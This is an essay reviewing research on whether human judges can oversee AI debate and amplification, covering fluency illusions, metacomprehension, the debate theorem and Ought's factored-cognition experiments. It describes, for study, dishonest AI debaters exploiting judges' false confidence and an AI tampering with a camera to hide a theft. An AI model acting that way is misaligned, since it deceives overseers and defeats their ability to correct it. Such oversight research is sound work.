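Students who called the instructor "effective at teaching" also felt they had learned more, by about half a standard deviation. Once the analysis included this rating, the type of class no longer made a significant difference to how much students felt they had learned. Deslauriers and colleagues treat the rating as a measure of fluency, because students said that "effective" meant clear explanations, good organisation and a smooth flow. But "the instructor taught well" and "I learned a lot" are similar opinions, so a correlation between them isn't surprising.

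The study compares two kinds of class, so it doesn't show that within a class, the students who felt they had learned most had learned least. Students who knew more mechanics beforehand judged their own learning somewhat better than the others. That is bad news for lay judges, who would probably know less about their subject than even the weaker students knew about mechanics. On average, the participants had scored about 80% on the Force Concept Inventory, a test of basic mechanics, before the experiment.

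A later trial with a very similar design found that students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, taught 146 second-year medical students about high blood pressure one day and how to read electrocardiograms the next. In the active sessions, teams discussed questions about patients before the instructor explained the answers. Students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher after these sessions than after lectures, and rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations higher.

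These students' feelings seem accurate overall, but not for the half with better earlier grades. That half felt that they had learned much more in the active session, by 0.48 standard deviations, but their test scores were only 0.05 higher, which could easily be chance. The weaker half felt about as positive about the active session, and they really had learned more in it.

The difference between the two trials probably comes from how hard the active sessions felt. The Harvard students struggled with problems they didn't know how to solve. The medical students had a minute or two to choose from given answers, and they were used to working in teams.

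In ordinary courses, students seem to react more like those at Harvard. Park, Harlow and colleagues (2021), in *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, surveyed 4,257 students in 25 science and engineering courses at one university. In lecture courses, 77% agreed they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in active-learning courses. Students in the active-learning courses also thought their instructors were better at running group work, which narrowed the gap slightly. The study didn't measure learning, so some of the students who said they had learned less may have been right.

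### A clear video that taught very little

*Saying the wrong thing* (Muller, Bewes and colleagues, 2008) tested whether a clear explanation is enough to correct a misconception. First-year physics students at the University of Sydney were asked to watch one of four online videos about Newton's first two laws. One was a concise seven-minute explanation. Another added interesting extras, such as why beginners find it easier to juggle with scarves. A third also stated common misconceptions and explained why they were wrong.

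In the last video, a student who holds those misconceptions talks to a tutor. The student says that a juggler's hand gives the ball a force, which dies away until it exactly balances gravity at the top of the throw. The tutor asks why, if the forces balance there, the ball doesn't keep doing what it's doing. The student suggests air resistance as the reason, gives that up, and admits to missing something.

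The 364 students in the analysis took the same 26-question test before and after watching a video. Those who saw the concise explanation gained 1.8 marks on average, and their median score rose from 8 to 9. The average gain was 2.4 marks for the explanation with extras, 4.4 for the video that refuted misconceptions, and 4.8 for the conversation. The last two were both about 0.8 standard deviations ahead of the concise explanation. Extra time can't explain this, because the explanation with extras was as long as the conversation.

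All four videos directly stated the answers to 12 of the questions, nearly half the test. Students who had just watched the concise version still typically got only nine questions right.

The researchers excluded 314 of the 678 people who started the study, mostly for not finishing or for watching more than one video. The rest worked unsupervised, so some may have looked things up or paid little attention. For students with the strongest background in physics, the differences between the videos were too small to be reliable.

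Muller and colleagues didn't ask these students how confident they were, but *Tackling misconceptions in introductory physics using multimedia presentations* (Muller and Sharma, 2012) examined students' perceptions of their learning, drawing on research with more than a thousand students over three years. It concluded that misconceptions give students a false sense of knowing, which leads them to put less effort into learning. Misconceptions also interfere with students' memory of the new ideas. For example, someone who hears that only gravity acts on a ball in the air may agree because they already believe in gravity, without noticing that the statement rules out the force they imagine in the ball.

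This is one of the better arguments for debate, because a judge who hears a misconception and then an objection to it is in much the same position as the viewers who learned most. But the student in the video gave way to the tutor, who was right, while in a debate the side with the misconception keeps arguing for it, perhaps very well.

### As sure of the wrong physics as of the right

*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (Kulgemeyer and Wittwer, 2022) compared a correct video about force with one that argues for a misconception. The participants were 149 trainee primary school teachers at a German university, most of whom hadn't taken physics in their last three years of school. Each watched one of the videos, which were both just over two minutes long and used the same narrator, drawings and example. In the correct video, a golf ball stops because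 friction acts on it, while in the misleading one it stops because it has used up the force stored inside it.

Afterwards, the participants rated whether the video was correct and understandable, whether they understood force, and whether they needed to learn more about it. They also took a test in which some answers matched Newton's physics and others matched the misconception.

| | Correct video | Misleading video |
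|---|---|---|
| Newtonian score, before and after | 45% → 63% | 48% → 50% |
| Misconception score, before and after | 33% → 35% | 34% → 65% |
| Belief of understanding (1 = strongest, 5 = weakest) | 1.71 | 1.66 |

Both groups learned what their video taught, and both were very sure that they had understood. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer expected the misleading video to be more convincing because it fits everyday experience, but the difference was far too small to support that. Even the viewers of the correct video were probably too confident, since they rated themselves highly but scored only 63%.

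In one sense, the viewers of the misleading video were right to think they had understood it. Someone who believed its explanation could use it to answer new questions. But the viewers couldn't tell that the explanation was false, which is the result a dishonest consultant would want. Breaking the explanation into smaller steps wouldn't prevent this, because the video was already short and easy to follow.

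The participants had some reason to trust a video their own university showed them. A judge who knows one side is wrong should be more careful, although the students Weijers and colleagues warned about their AI partner were still not very critical of it. More importantly, each participant saw only one video. In a debate, the judge would see both videos, and the contradiction might be enough to make the judge doubt the stored force. This study can't show whether it would, or which video the judge would choose.

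Outside the laboratory, people often see only one explanation. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer describe a German YouTube video that introduces force by saying that a car "has got a lot of force". By June 2021, the video had nearly 600,000 views, 7,441 likes and 153 dislikes. One viewer thanked the makers for explaining it much better than a teacher.

### Why ease feels like understanding

People rarely check what they know by going through all of it. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024), people rely on cues, such as how familiar a topic seems or how easily they can process it. Psychologists call this ease "processing fluency". It is often a good cue, because material that is hard to process is usually hard to remember as well. It misleads people when material is easy to process for reasons that don't make it easier to remember.

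Deslauriers and colleagues describe an experiment in which students watched a five-minute video of a lecturer who either spoke fluently or mumbled and avoided eye contact. Those who saw the fluent version expected to remember more, but both groups remembered about the same amount. An AI system trained to persuade judges is likely to be fluent whether or not it is right.

Another reason is that people confuse a rough idea of how something works with a detailed one. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. Their participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then used it to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener. They were then asked to explain step by step how four of these work, leaving no gaps in the chain of causes. After that, they answered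 a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of how things work lower after trying to explain them. Gaviria and Corredor cite an estimate of 0.49 standard deviations for the size of this illusion of understanding, based on two of the original experiments. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. They notice at once when they have forgotten a capital city, but if they know that a zip has teeth and a slider, they can easily feel that they know the rest.

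Part of the illusion of understanding may come from how people interpret the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that a person who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know which button to press, not to learn about radio waves. People who rate their understanding highly may be thinking of how to use the device. Similarly, a debate judge asked whether a step in an argument follows could instead judge whether they see what the step is for.

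Expertise doesn't reliably keep people from overestimating what they understand. In a study by Fisher and Keil that Gaviria and Corredor describe, graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics. In the Harvard study, students with more knowledge did judge themselves more accurately, but they were judging their grasp of a lesson they had just had, while the graduates were judging what they still knew from their degrees. A physicist who judges a debate in an area they studied long ago may overestimate their understanding as the graduates did.

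### How well do readers judge what they have read?

Reading a text is closer to what a judge does than thinking about zips. In a typical experiment, people read several texts, rate how well they understood each one, and then take a test on each. Researchers often compare the ratings with the scores using a statistic called gamma:

γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

For each reader, C is the number of pairs of texts in which the higher-rated text also got the higher test score. D is the number in which the higher-rated text got the lower score, and ties don't count. A reader who always ranks the texts correctly has a gamma of 1, and one who guesses has a gamma of about 0.

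*Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* reports that the correlation between how well readers think they understood a text and how well they score on a test of it averages about 0.25 to 0.27 across studies. At 0.27, readers comparing two texts correctly pick the one they understood better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Mind the Gap Between Comprehension and Metacomprehension*, a meta-analysis of this research by Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), calls learners "strikingly poor" at monitoring their comprehension.

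Some of this weakness comes from the tests. If a test has only a few questions on each text, luck affects the scores, and even a reader with perfect insight would have a gamma below 1. On the other hand, gamma ignores general overconfidence. A reader could correctly rank the texts by how well they had understood them and still greatly overestimate their understanding of every one.

Easy texts can also make laypeople too ready to rely on their own judgement. In *When Science Becomes Too Easy*, Lisa Scharrer and colleagues (2017) had laypeople read real articles about science, some written for the public and some for experts. After reading the popular articles, they agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their judgements of them. Scharrer and colleagues argue that popular science leads people to underrate how much they depend on experts.

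Readers can reasonably agree more readily with an article they can follow, but popular articles are clear partly because they leave out complications, and a reader who doesn't know what is missing can't allow for it. Recursive explanation also aims to make every step easy to follow. The judge's confidence is justified if the steps are complete, but the judge may feel just as confident when a debater has made them easy by leaving something out, and then only the opponent can point out the gap.

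### When the explanation comes from an AI

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with the models' explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

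People's estimates improved when the researchers changed the wording to reflect how confident the model was. That could help with an assistant trying to be honest. A debater that loses whenever the judge prefers the other side has little reason to express doubt, and a consultant with the wrong answer has even less. Models have become much more accurate since that study, so trusting them is more often justified, but this doesn't make a long explanation a better sign of a correct answer.

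Steyvers and colleagues measured people's confidence in the AI's answer. AI help can inflate people's confidence in their own understanding too, as it apparently did for the Turkish students who used the hint-giving chatbot.

A 2026 essay, *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, offers an explanation that would apply to both cases. People may count what they can easily get from a search engine or an AI as their own knowledge. If they also regard the source as an authority, they may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. The essay predicts that these illusions will grow as information becomes easier to get. It offers no experimental evidence, but its argument fits the results on fluency quite well.

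### Which remedies work?

People could test their understanding by trying to explain the idea themselves. In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, this lowered people's ratings of their own understanding, but lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people who try to explain one thing also lower their ratings of how well they understand unrelated things. A judge who fails to explain one step might therefore become less sure of the whole argument, including the steps they had understood.

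People tend to remain overconfident even after explaining what they have studied. *Does increasing social presence enhance the effectiveness of writing explanations?* reports an experiment in which students studied some material and then recalled it, explained it in writing, explained it in a chat or explained it aloud. All four groups overestimated their understanding, by 0.50 to 0.85 standard deviations. Those who explained aloud overestimated least, but the differences between groups could be due to chance. A judge who has explained an argument aloud can therefore still be quite wrong about having understood it. Explaining may still help, because every group did something active with the material and the experiment didn't compare them with students who only studied it.

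Waiting before testing oneself has a much larger effect. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* describes an experiment by Thiede and colleagues in which adults wrote down a few keywords for each text some time after reading it, then rated their understanding. Their ratings reached a gamma of about 0.70, compared with the usual 0.27 for adults. A gamma of 0.70 means that the ratings put two texts in the right order about 85% of the time. Sixth-graders who did the same in another study reached only about 0.40.

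The delay probably helps because the wording of a text is still fresh immediately after reading, so everything seems easy to recall. Later, people can produce good keywords only for the texts whose main ideas they took in. Judges normally give their verdict straight after the last speech, when their feelings of understanding are likely to be least informative. It would be easy to have them judge another debate first and then write down what they remember of the original argument.

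Having judges rate their learning after a delay would improve their self-assessment more than their understanding. *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts* (Hausman and Kubik, 2023) found that 210 participants understood texts no better a week later if they had rated their learning after a delay than if they had reread the texts. Telling them to recall the text silently before rating made no difference. Ariel, Karpicke and colleagues (2021) also found that rating one's learning mostly didn't help, but people who had to retrieve the content first learned much more. They think people don't usually retrieve the content unless someone tells them to. Hausman and Kubik's participants may have skipped the silent recall, or rereading may have been a stronger comparison. Either way, it seems safer to have judges write their answers down.

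The evidence on whether feedback can train judges to be more realistic about their own understanding is discouraging. *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* (2026) describes four experiments on illusions such as the belief that words in large print are easier to remember. Neither feedback on people's performance nor feedback on their judgments reliably cured these illusions. The belief about large print weakened with practice, with or without feedback, when people also had a better cue to go by. In a meta-analysis of 35 studies on problem solving, Janssen and Lazonder (2024) found that training and prompts of all kinds improved the accuracy of people's self-monitoring by only 0.25 standard deviations on average.

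Judges could also write down a prediction before they hear an explanation. Pan and Sana (2021) found in four experiments that people who guessed the answers to questions before reading encyclopaedia passages remembered 0.30 standard deviations more than people who took practice tests after reading. The experiments measured memory, up to two days later, so they don't show that guessing makes people better judges of their own understanding. But someone who has written down that a thrown ball needs an upward force can't easily tell themselves afterwards that they knew the right answer all along. This only works if they learn that they were wrong, and in a debate their only evidence of that would be the opponent's claim.

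Transfer questions test understanding without relying on self-assessment. Fourteen of the 26 questions in the Sydney experiment asked students to apply Newton's laws to situations the videos hadn't covered, and confidence alone wouldn't have improved a student's score on them. But someone has to know the correct answers. A viewer of the misleading golf ball video could answer many questions about stored force consistently and without hesitation, and only someone who knew Newtonian physics would notice that the answers were wrong.

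### What a judge's confidence is worth

We can use these results to estimate roughly how informative it is when a judge says "I understand this step". If judges answer only yes or no, gamma depends only on the odds ratio, which is the odds of a yes for a step the judge understands divided by the odds of a yes for a step the judge doesn't. The odds ratio equals (1 + γ) / (1 − γ), or about 1.74 for a gamma of 0.27.

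Suppose judges say they understand 70% of the steps they really do understand. With an odds ratio of 1.74, they will also say they understand about 57% of the steps they don't. If there was an even chance that a judge understood a particular step, the judge's claim to understand it raises that chance to only 55%. With a gamma of 0.70, as after the delayed keywords, judges would say they understand about 29% of the steps they don't, and a claim to understand would raise the chance to 71%.

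In the earlier illustration with five ideas, if the judge said they understood all five, the chance that they could apply them all correctly would rise from about a third to about 39%, or to 61% if they answered after a delayed self-test. These figures treat the ideas as independent and assume that people judge their understanding of a step in an argument about as well as their understanding of a whole text. Understanding of a single step may be easier to judge because the step contains less to overlook, or harder because it gives the judge little to test themselves on.

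A judge's confidence may be an even worse guide to whether a step is true than to whether they have understood it. Viewers of the correct and misleading videos were almost equally confident, so nobody could have told from a viewer's confidence alone which video they had seen. Bowman's rule would have let both groups move away from 50-50, including the group that the misleading video had sent in the wrong direction. An opponent might prevent this by giving the judge a reason to doubt, but then the protection comes from the opponent rather than from the judge's sense of having understood.

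Doubt isn't a reliable sign of misunderstanding either, since the Harvard students felt less sure after the classes that taught them more. But misplaced doubt usually does less harm than misplaced confidence. A judge who understands an argument but feels confused leaves the question open, while one who feels sure of a false argument gives the wrong answer. If developers then use that verdict for training, they reward the system that made the false argument.

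When someone knows the answers to written transfer questions on the same ideas, developers would do better to weight each verdict by the judge's score on those questions than by the judge's confidence. Such questions are easy to find for physics that humans already understand. If only the AI has the concept, developers could test the judge on the ideas leading up to it, but for the last step they would have little besides the judge's confidence and any objections the opponent had raised.

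## Can an argument be cut into steps a layperson already understands?

Slow learning and misplaced confidence would matter much less if judges never had to learn the new concept. Recursive explanation might make this possible, because debaters might always be able to reach a step that uses only ideas the judge already has. A theorem about debate seems to support this, but it doesn't address unfamiliar concepts.

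### What the theorem shows

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program, H, that must run in polynomial time. The number of operations it needs can grow only as some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. On its own, such a program can solve the class of problems called P. If a much more powerful system supplies an answer and the program only has to check it, the class becomes NP. For example, checking a completed large sudoku is much easier than filling one in.

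An opponent extends the judge's reach further. If each side makes one statement, the first debater can be sure of winning when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question, x is the first debater's statement, y is the opponent's reply, and H gives 1 when the judge sides with the first debater. Longer debates add more statements, alternating between "there is" and "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if doing so takes exponential time. One such problem is working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both sides play perfectly.

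Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 78,498 primes below a million, but to check this directly, a judge would have to test a million numbers. In a debate, the first debater also has to say how many of the primes are below 500,000 (41,538) and how many are above it (36,960), and the judge checks that the two figures add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of these figures is wrong too. The opponent picks a half whose figure is wrong, the first debater splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge tests that number to decide who is right, after doing only about 20 additions.

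The same method shortens an argument that consists of one long chain. The first debater states what the first half of the chain establishes, and the opponent chooses which half to dispute. About ten such choices narrow a chain of a thousand steps to a single step. To keep the debate on one path, Irving and colleagues want debaters to lose if they switch arguments. If the debater who proposed Alaska responds to the opponent's suggestion of Bali by suggesting Hawaii, they concede that Alaska wasn't the best answer.

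They also want the debate to continue until one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than stop as soon as the judge feels able to decide. This seems sensible, given how poorly people judge their own understanding. In the holiday example, the judge could have happily decided for Bali before hearing about the passport.

The theorem assumes perfect debaters, and Irving and colleagues describe it as only an analogy for debates between real AI systems. Real debaters may be unable to find the false half, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments. The theorem also allows a different judge for each problem, and this assumption matters more for lay judges. In the prime-number debate, the judge is a program that can already add and test whether a number is prime, so the debaters never have to teach it anything.

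The judge in Irving and colleagues' own experiment also had the concepts it needed. It was an image classifier that had already learned what digits look like, and it had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debating programs competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. A layperson watching a physics debate, by contrast, can see every word and still lack the concepts needed to judge it.

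### A tree with 243 leaves

Suppose a new concept rests on three simpler ones, each of those rests on three more, and everything is familiar after five levels. The fully expanded explanation ends in 243 familiar ideas (3⁵), with 121 unfamiliar concepts above them (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81). If a learner needed eight two-minute attempts to get reasonably good at each unfamiliar concept, learning them all would take about 32 hours. A debate follows only one path of five steps from top to bottom.

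In real subjects, the same concepts keep coming up. Energy might appear in dozens of places in the tree, but a learner only has to learn it once. If no level contained more than five different concepts, there would be 19 unfamiliar ones instead of 121, and learning them would take about five hours instead of 32. This helps someone who wants to learn the whole subject, but not a judge who has only a few minutes to decide about one step they don't understand.

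The path also might not end in a familiar idea. When the first debater explains a claim, they assert that three simpler claims are true and that together these establish the original claim. Rafael Harth, who has written a series of essays on factored cognition, counts this second assertion as one more claim that the opponent can attack. The example then has four branches at each level and 1,024 possible paths, of which only 243 never lead to a dispute about whether the simpler claims establish the one above them. If the opponent attacks the inference at the top, the judge has to decide whether three unfamiliar ideas establish a fourth. The first debater can explain further, but the explanation will be about those same unfamiliar ideas.

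In Harth's idealised version of debate, the first debater loses unless the judge can verify the final step, so a dishonest opponent with a weak case will steer the debate to the step the judge finds hardest. Splitting an argument into a hundred easy steps and one hard one therefore doesn't help much if the opponent can always choose the hard one.

Harth gives an example from linear algebra, a proof that certain mathematical objects can't exist, and splits it into seven claims. One of them is

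λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾

Anyone who remembers school algebra can check this without knowing that λ stands for an eigenvalue. Only two of the seven claims require the debater to explain a concept from the field. An honest opponent could show almost any judge a mistake in the algebra. But if the proof were correct, a dishonest opponent would probably attack one of the two claims that use unfamiliar concepts.

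Harth is still fairly optimistic about debate and puts the chance that the idealised version works at around 60%. Harth's reason is that following an argument seems to take only a limited set of skills, since formal logic reduces any proof to a small number of basic rules. This is a good argument about proofs but a weaker one about debates in ordinary language, where a judge has to know what the words mean before applying any rules to them.

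### Can people who know only algebra invent something that needs calculus?

Amplification relies even more on small steps, because the people in the tree have to find the answer as well as check it. Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, imagines a team whose members each work for a single day. They are clever but start out knowing only arithmetic, and by the end of the day they can understand algebra. He asks how such a team could invent Hessian-free optimization.

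This is a method for training neural networks. Training usually follows the slope, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It can work better if it also uses how the slope itself changes, which requires second derivatives. A network with a million weights has about a million million of these, in a table called the Hessian. The method uses the information in the table without writing the table out.

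Yudkowsky chose this example because no everyday comparison captures it. People can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but they can't design anything with Hessian-free optimization unless they understand calculus mathematically. Even if a good comparison existed, someone who didn't know calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

The team might succeed if its members acted as clerks, each following rules for handling symbols that meant nothing to them. Yudkowsky compares this to the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following instructions. His answers can be excellent even though he doesn't understand them. Similarly, a team of good and careful people could produce a design without any of them being able to tell whether its purpose was good or bad. This would defeat the purpose of having people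 in the tree for oversight, because they can judge only what they understand.

In his replies in the same document, Christiano agreed that a system of well-meaning parts can behave badly, but thought dangerous behaviour comes from particular kinds of optimization, such as a powerful search for whatever wins approval. A team that never starts such a search could be safe even though nobody in it understands the whole. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far people can divide up cognitive work, and wanted to settle it by experiment.

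In the discussion that followed, Christiano described how a team might share an idea that is too big for any one member. Suppose a theory places two constraints on the world, A and B. One person can work out what follows from A and another what follows from B, and a third can combine their results. Christiano argued that people can distribute anything they can formalise, including calculus, and that intuition only gets them to the same conclusions faster.

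This seems right about calculus. Someone who has learned only the rule can work out that the derivative of x² is 2x without knowing what a derivative is. But that person is close to being one of Yudkowsky's clerks. Christiano expected people to learn to split up such problems without becoming "human transistors", and he thought good demonstrations might appear within one or two years. When someone asked two years later whether they had, he replied "I think not" and said progress had been much slower than he had hoped, though he was happy with it overall.

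One commenter thought the answer depends on how much time each person has. A team of scientists with a week each could probably make almost any discovery, the commenter argued, because each might need only a day or two to catch up on earlier work, but no number of scientists with ten minutes each would ever catch up. Christiano was more optimistic about short shifts, but the evidence on learning seems to support the commenter. If a person needs four to seven hours to learn five new ideas, someone with a week has plenty of time left to use them, but the copies in Ought's thought experiment, who have 15 minutes each, would barely have started learning them.

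### Steps that people can't take apart

Harth uses the term "cognitive primitive" for a mental step that a person performs whole, without being able to break it down or explain it. For example, people solve 5 × 8 by remembering the answer, and they catch a ball without knowing how they worked out where it would land. Cognitive primitives vary from person to person. A programmer knows at once that 2¹⁰ is 1,024, while most people have to keep doubling. A strong chess player can glance at a position and see that White is better.

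According to Harth, any scheme that divides up thinking must either rely on the primitives people already have or help them acquire new ones. People usually acquire primitives by seeing many examples, sometimes over thousands of hours, so an oversight scheme can't teach many new ones. Developers could start with experts, who already have many primitives in their own field, but the scheme couldn't add many more.

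The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is the extreme case. Given a difficult problem, he could apparently see that the answer should be a continued fraction, a fraction with further fractions nested inside it, and then see which one. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has described such flashes of insight as the hard cases for factored cognition. Harth thinks they differ from ordinary thinking mainly in how much the brain does in one step. In both insight and ordinary thinking, people become aware of a result without seeing how the brain produced it.

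This is less of a problem for debate than it seems, because the judge doesn't have to come up with the continued fraction. Other mathematicians later proved many of Ramanujan's results in steps that their colleagues could check. The problem is harder when experts also need their intuition to check an answer. A radiologist may be able to point to the part of a scan that looks wrong, but a layperson still has to decide whether it looks wrong, without having seen the thousands of scans that taught the radiologist the difference.

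Christiano acknowledges that a skill of this kind may exist only in the connections of one person's brain, so it can be used only by showing that person the problem. A team couldn't recover the skill by asking questions and would have to relearn it from the data. He doesn't think this rules out amplification, which was never supposed to supply facts about the world without observing it. But relearning the skill could take a very long time.

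Harth also doubts that a team can ask the right questions. People who work on a problem for a long time keep changing their minds about which questions matter, because each answer helps them ask better ones. Suppose, as a simple model, that each answer improves a person's grasp of the problem by a fixed percentage, and that these gains compound. Someone who has time for 20 questions and gains 10% from each improves by a factor of about 7 (1.1²⁰), while someone who spends years on 20,000 questions and gains only 0.1% from each improves by a factor of nearly 500 million (1.001²⁰⁰⁰⁰).

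Nobody has measured whether understanding compounds like this, and it surely doesn't do so indefinitely. Still, the model plausibly explains why many brief contributions might not equal a single long one. It is mainly an argument against amplification, because in a debate the AI systems have already explored the problem and choose the questions themselves. That is probably why Harth is more optimistic about debate.

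Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about how the brain works, has a different objection. He thinks understanding consists of a huge number of small ideas, each of which comes to mind when it is relevant. For example, programmers can safely assume that code in the language Python runs the same way on Windows and on a Mac. This isn't quite true, but other ideas come to mind when the exceptions matter, one when the code contains the location of a file and another when it draws a window on the screen. Byrnes compares factored cognition to a meeting at which people each present a report and then leave, so they can't correct later mistakes that they would have caught.

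A debate at least includes one expert. If a debater claims that some code will work on both systems, the opponent can object that it contains a file location. But the first debater may reply that this location causes no trouble, and then the judge needs to know which exceptions matter. An experienced programmer would have an immediate intuition about this, but a layperson would need another explanation, which will probably have exceptions too. Byrnes calls himself only cautiously pessimistic and thinks the idea is worth trying.

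### What happened when people tried it

*Solving math problems by relay* describes an autumn 2018 test of a simple version of factored cognition on programming problems. Each participant worked on a problem for ten minutes, then handed notes and code to someone new to the problem. The teams solved some of the problems but were less efficient than one person working alone.

One participant recalled sometimes opening a ten-page document and spending the whole ten minutes reading it. The participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear task that required no knowledge of the rest. On a problem about primes, for instance, someone had worked out that the team needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could write in ten minutes. This fits the theory well, since a primality test is a self-contained step for anyone who can program. An organiser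 cautioned against drawing many conclusions from the relay experiment, because the poor results could also have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

Ought (2020) tested something closer to a judge's task. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive view of relations between men and women. The expert then defended the claim with simpler claims, each backed by short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and the argument passed only if every step did.

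The experiment covered 49 claims, 24 of them true. The researchers chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the results, so that at least 80% of the accepted claims were true.

| What the judges were given | Correct verdicts | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 8% | 100% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 36% | 82% |
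| Simpler claims and quotations, one step at a time | 69% | 42% | 91% |

The figure of 100% means little, because the judges accepted only two claims in that condition. With the longest arguments, they accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. Rejecting nearly all false claims would be a useful safeguard if the result were reliable, but two other ways of combining the same estimates reduced the share of correct verdicts to 59% and 55%. The judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Ought couldn't show that the longest arguments worked better than quotations alone.

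Under one of the less favourable rules, nine false claims were accepted, and in eight of these cases the judges failed to notice that a crucial piece of evidence was missing. One of the false claims was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims were that the review emphasised the film's politics and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spreading. Together they seem to establish the claim, but the judges missed that the reviewer was pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history, not by the spread of its political message.

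In other cases, no short quotation could settle the matter. One false claim was that a film was about a group of high-school activists. It was supported by two quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", while the evidence that they were older was scattered across the review. A review can also praise a film for two paragraphs without any single sentence that clearly does so. Ought expected larger trees and better instructions to help. Letting the second expert state objections in their own words would probably have exposed the mistake about China.

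All the judges already understood the concepts involved, such as what a film is and what it means to be glad. If people find it hard to judge isolated steps about film reviews, they are unlikely to find it easier when the steps also contain new physics. But these judges saw far less than a judge in a debate, who normally reads the whole exchange and can compare its parts.

Harth predicted with 85% confidence that Ought wouldn't get people new to a subject to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook if each worked for at most 30 minutes. Failing that test wouldn't refute factored cognition, because the proposal relies on far more copies than the number of people any experiment can recruit, but it does mean the evidence for the idea comes mostly from theory and small tasks.

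### Could the AI teach the judge instead?

If the steps can't always be made simple enough for the judge, the AI could try to teach the judge enough to understand them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) discusses this option using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond by predicting what a security camera will show and choosing actions that lead to good-looking pictures. The system might find a way to tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears to be in place after a thief has taken it. It would know about the tampering in some sense, because otherwise it couldn't predict the picture, and the problem is how to train it to tell people.

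Developers could train the system on questions that people can answer correctly. But it might then learn to give whatever answer a person would believe after watching the video, instead of the truth as far as it knows. Both ways of answering give the same answers on the training questions. They give different answers when the tampering relies on something people don't understand, such as an obscure property of transistors that corrupts the computer's memory.

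One proposed solution is to have AI assistants do science and explain the results, so that the people who write the training answers eventually understand transistors as well as the system does. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and that methods such as debate and amplification work as intended. They object that learning to predict something may take far fewer resources than learning to explain it. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts their weights to reduce errors, and nothing in that process favours ideas that people could follow. For example, training a future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does, so developers who insisted on explanations could fall behind.

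A more radical proposal is to search directly for the change in people's beliefs that would let them make the best predictions. Christiano and colleagues worry that the best set of beliefs might not contain familiar concepts such as diamonds or thieves. People who adopted those beliefs could predict every pixel of the video and still not know how to tell whether the diamond was safe. They suggest that the connection might "click into place" after people had studied the new model of the world directly for perhaps a few years, even if they would have needed thousands of years to discover it themselves.

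These objections show that teaching the overseer could fail, not that it usually will. Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case and reject a method if they can think of one plausible situation where it fails. For many subjects, an AI system may be able to explain what it knows with reasonable effort. But their objection concerns only the effort of producing the explanation. A judge would still have to learn from it, which could take "a few years" or longer, and the judge may have only an afternoon.

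### Which claims can be split up?

The claim about supersymmetry, that the symmetry is broken because the lowest-energy state has an energy above zero, comes apart better than one might expect. In simplified form, a debater could defend it with four statements:

- The energy of a state is a sum of the squares of certain quantities.
- A sum of squares is zero only if every quantity in it is zero.
- These quantities are all zero exactly when the symmetry leaves the state unchanged.
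- "Spontaneously broken" means that the symmetry doesn't leave the lowest-energy state unchanged.

A careful layperson can check the statement about sums of squares and see that the four statements together imply the conclusion. If the energy is above zero, at least one of the quantities isn't zero, so the symmetry changes the state, which is what "broken" means. Although the subject is far more difficult, this inference is easier to check than the one about the film in China, because the statements are precise enough to rule out a subtle leap in reasoning.

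The layperson can't tell whether the energy is a sum of squares or what it means for a symmetry to change a state. A debater could turn much of this into algebra too, and a patient judge might follow it symbol by symbol. The judge would then know that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but not whether the definitions are right. If a dishonest debater had slightly altered a definition, the judge could discover this by checking a textbook, but no textbook would cover a concept that an AI system had just invented.

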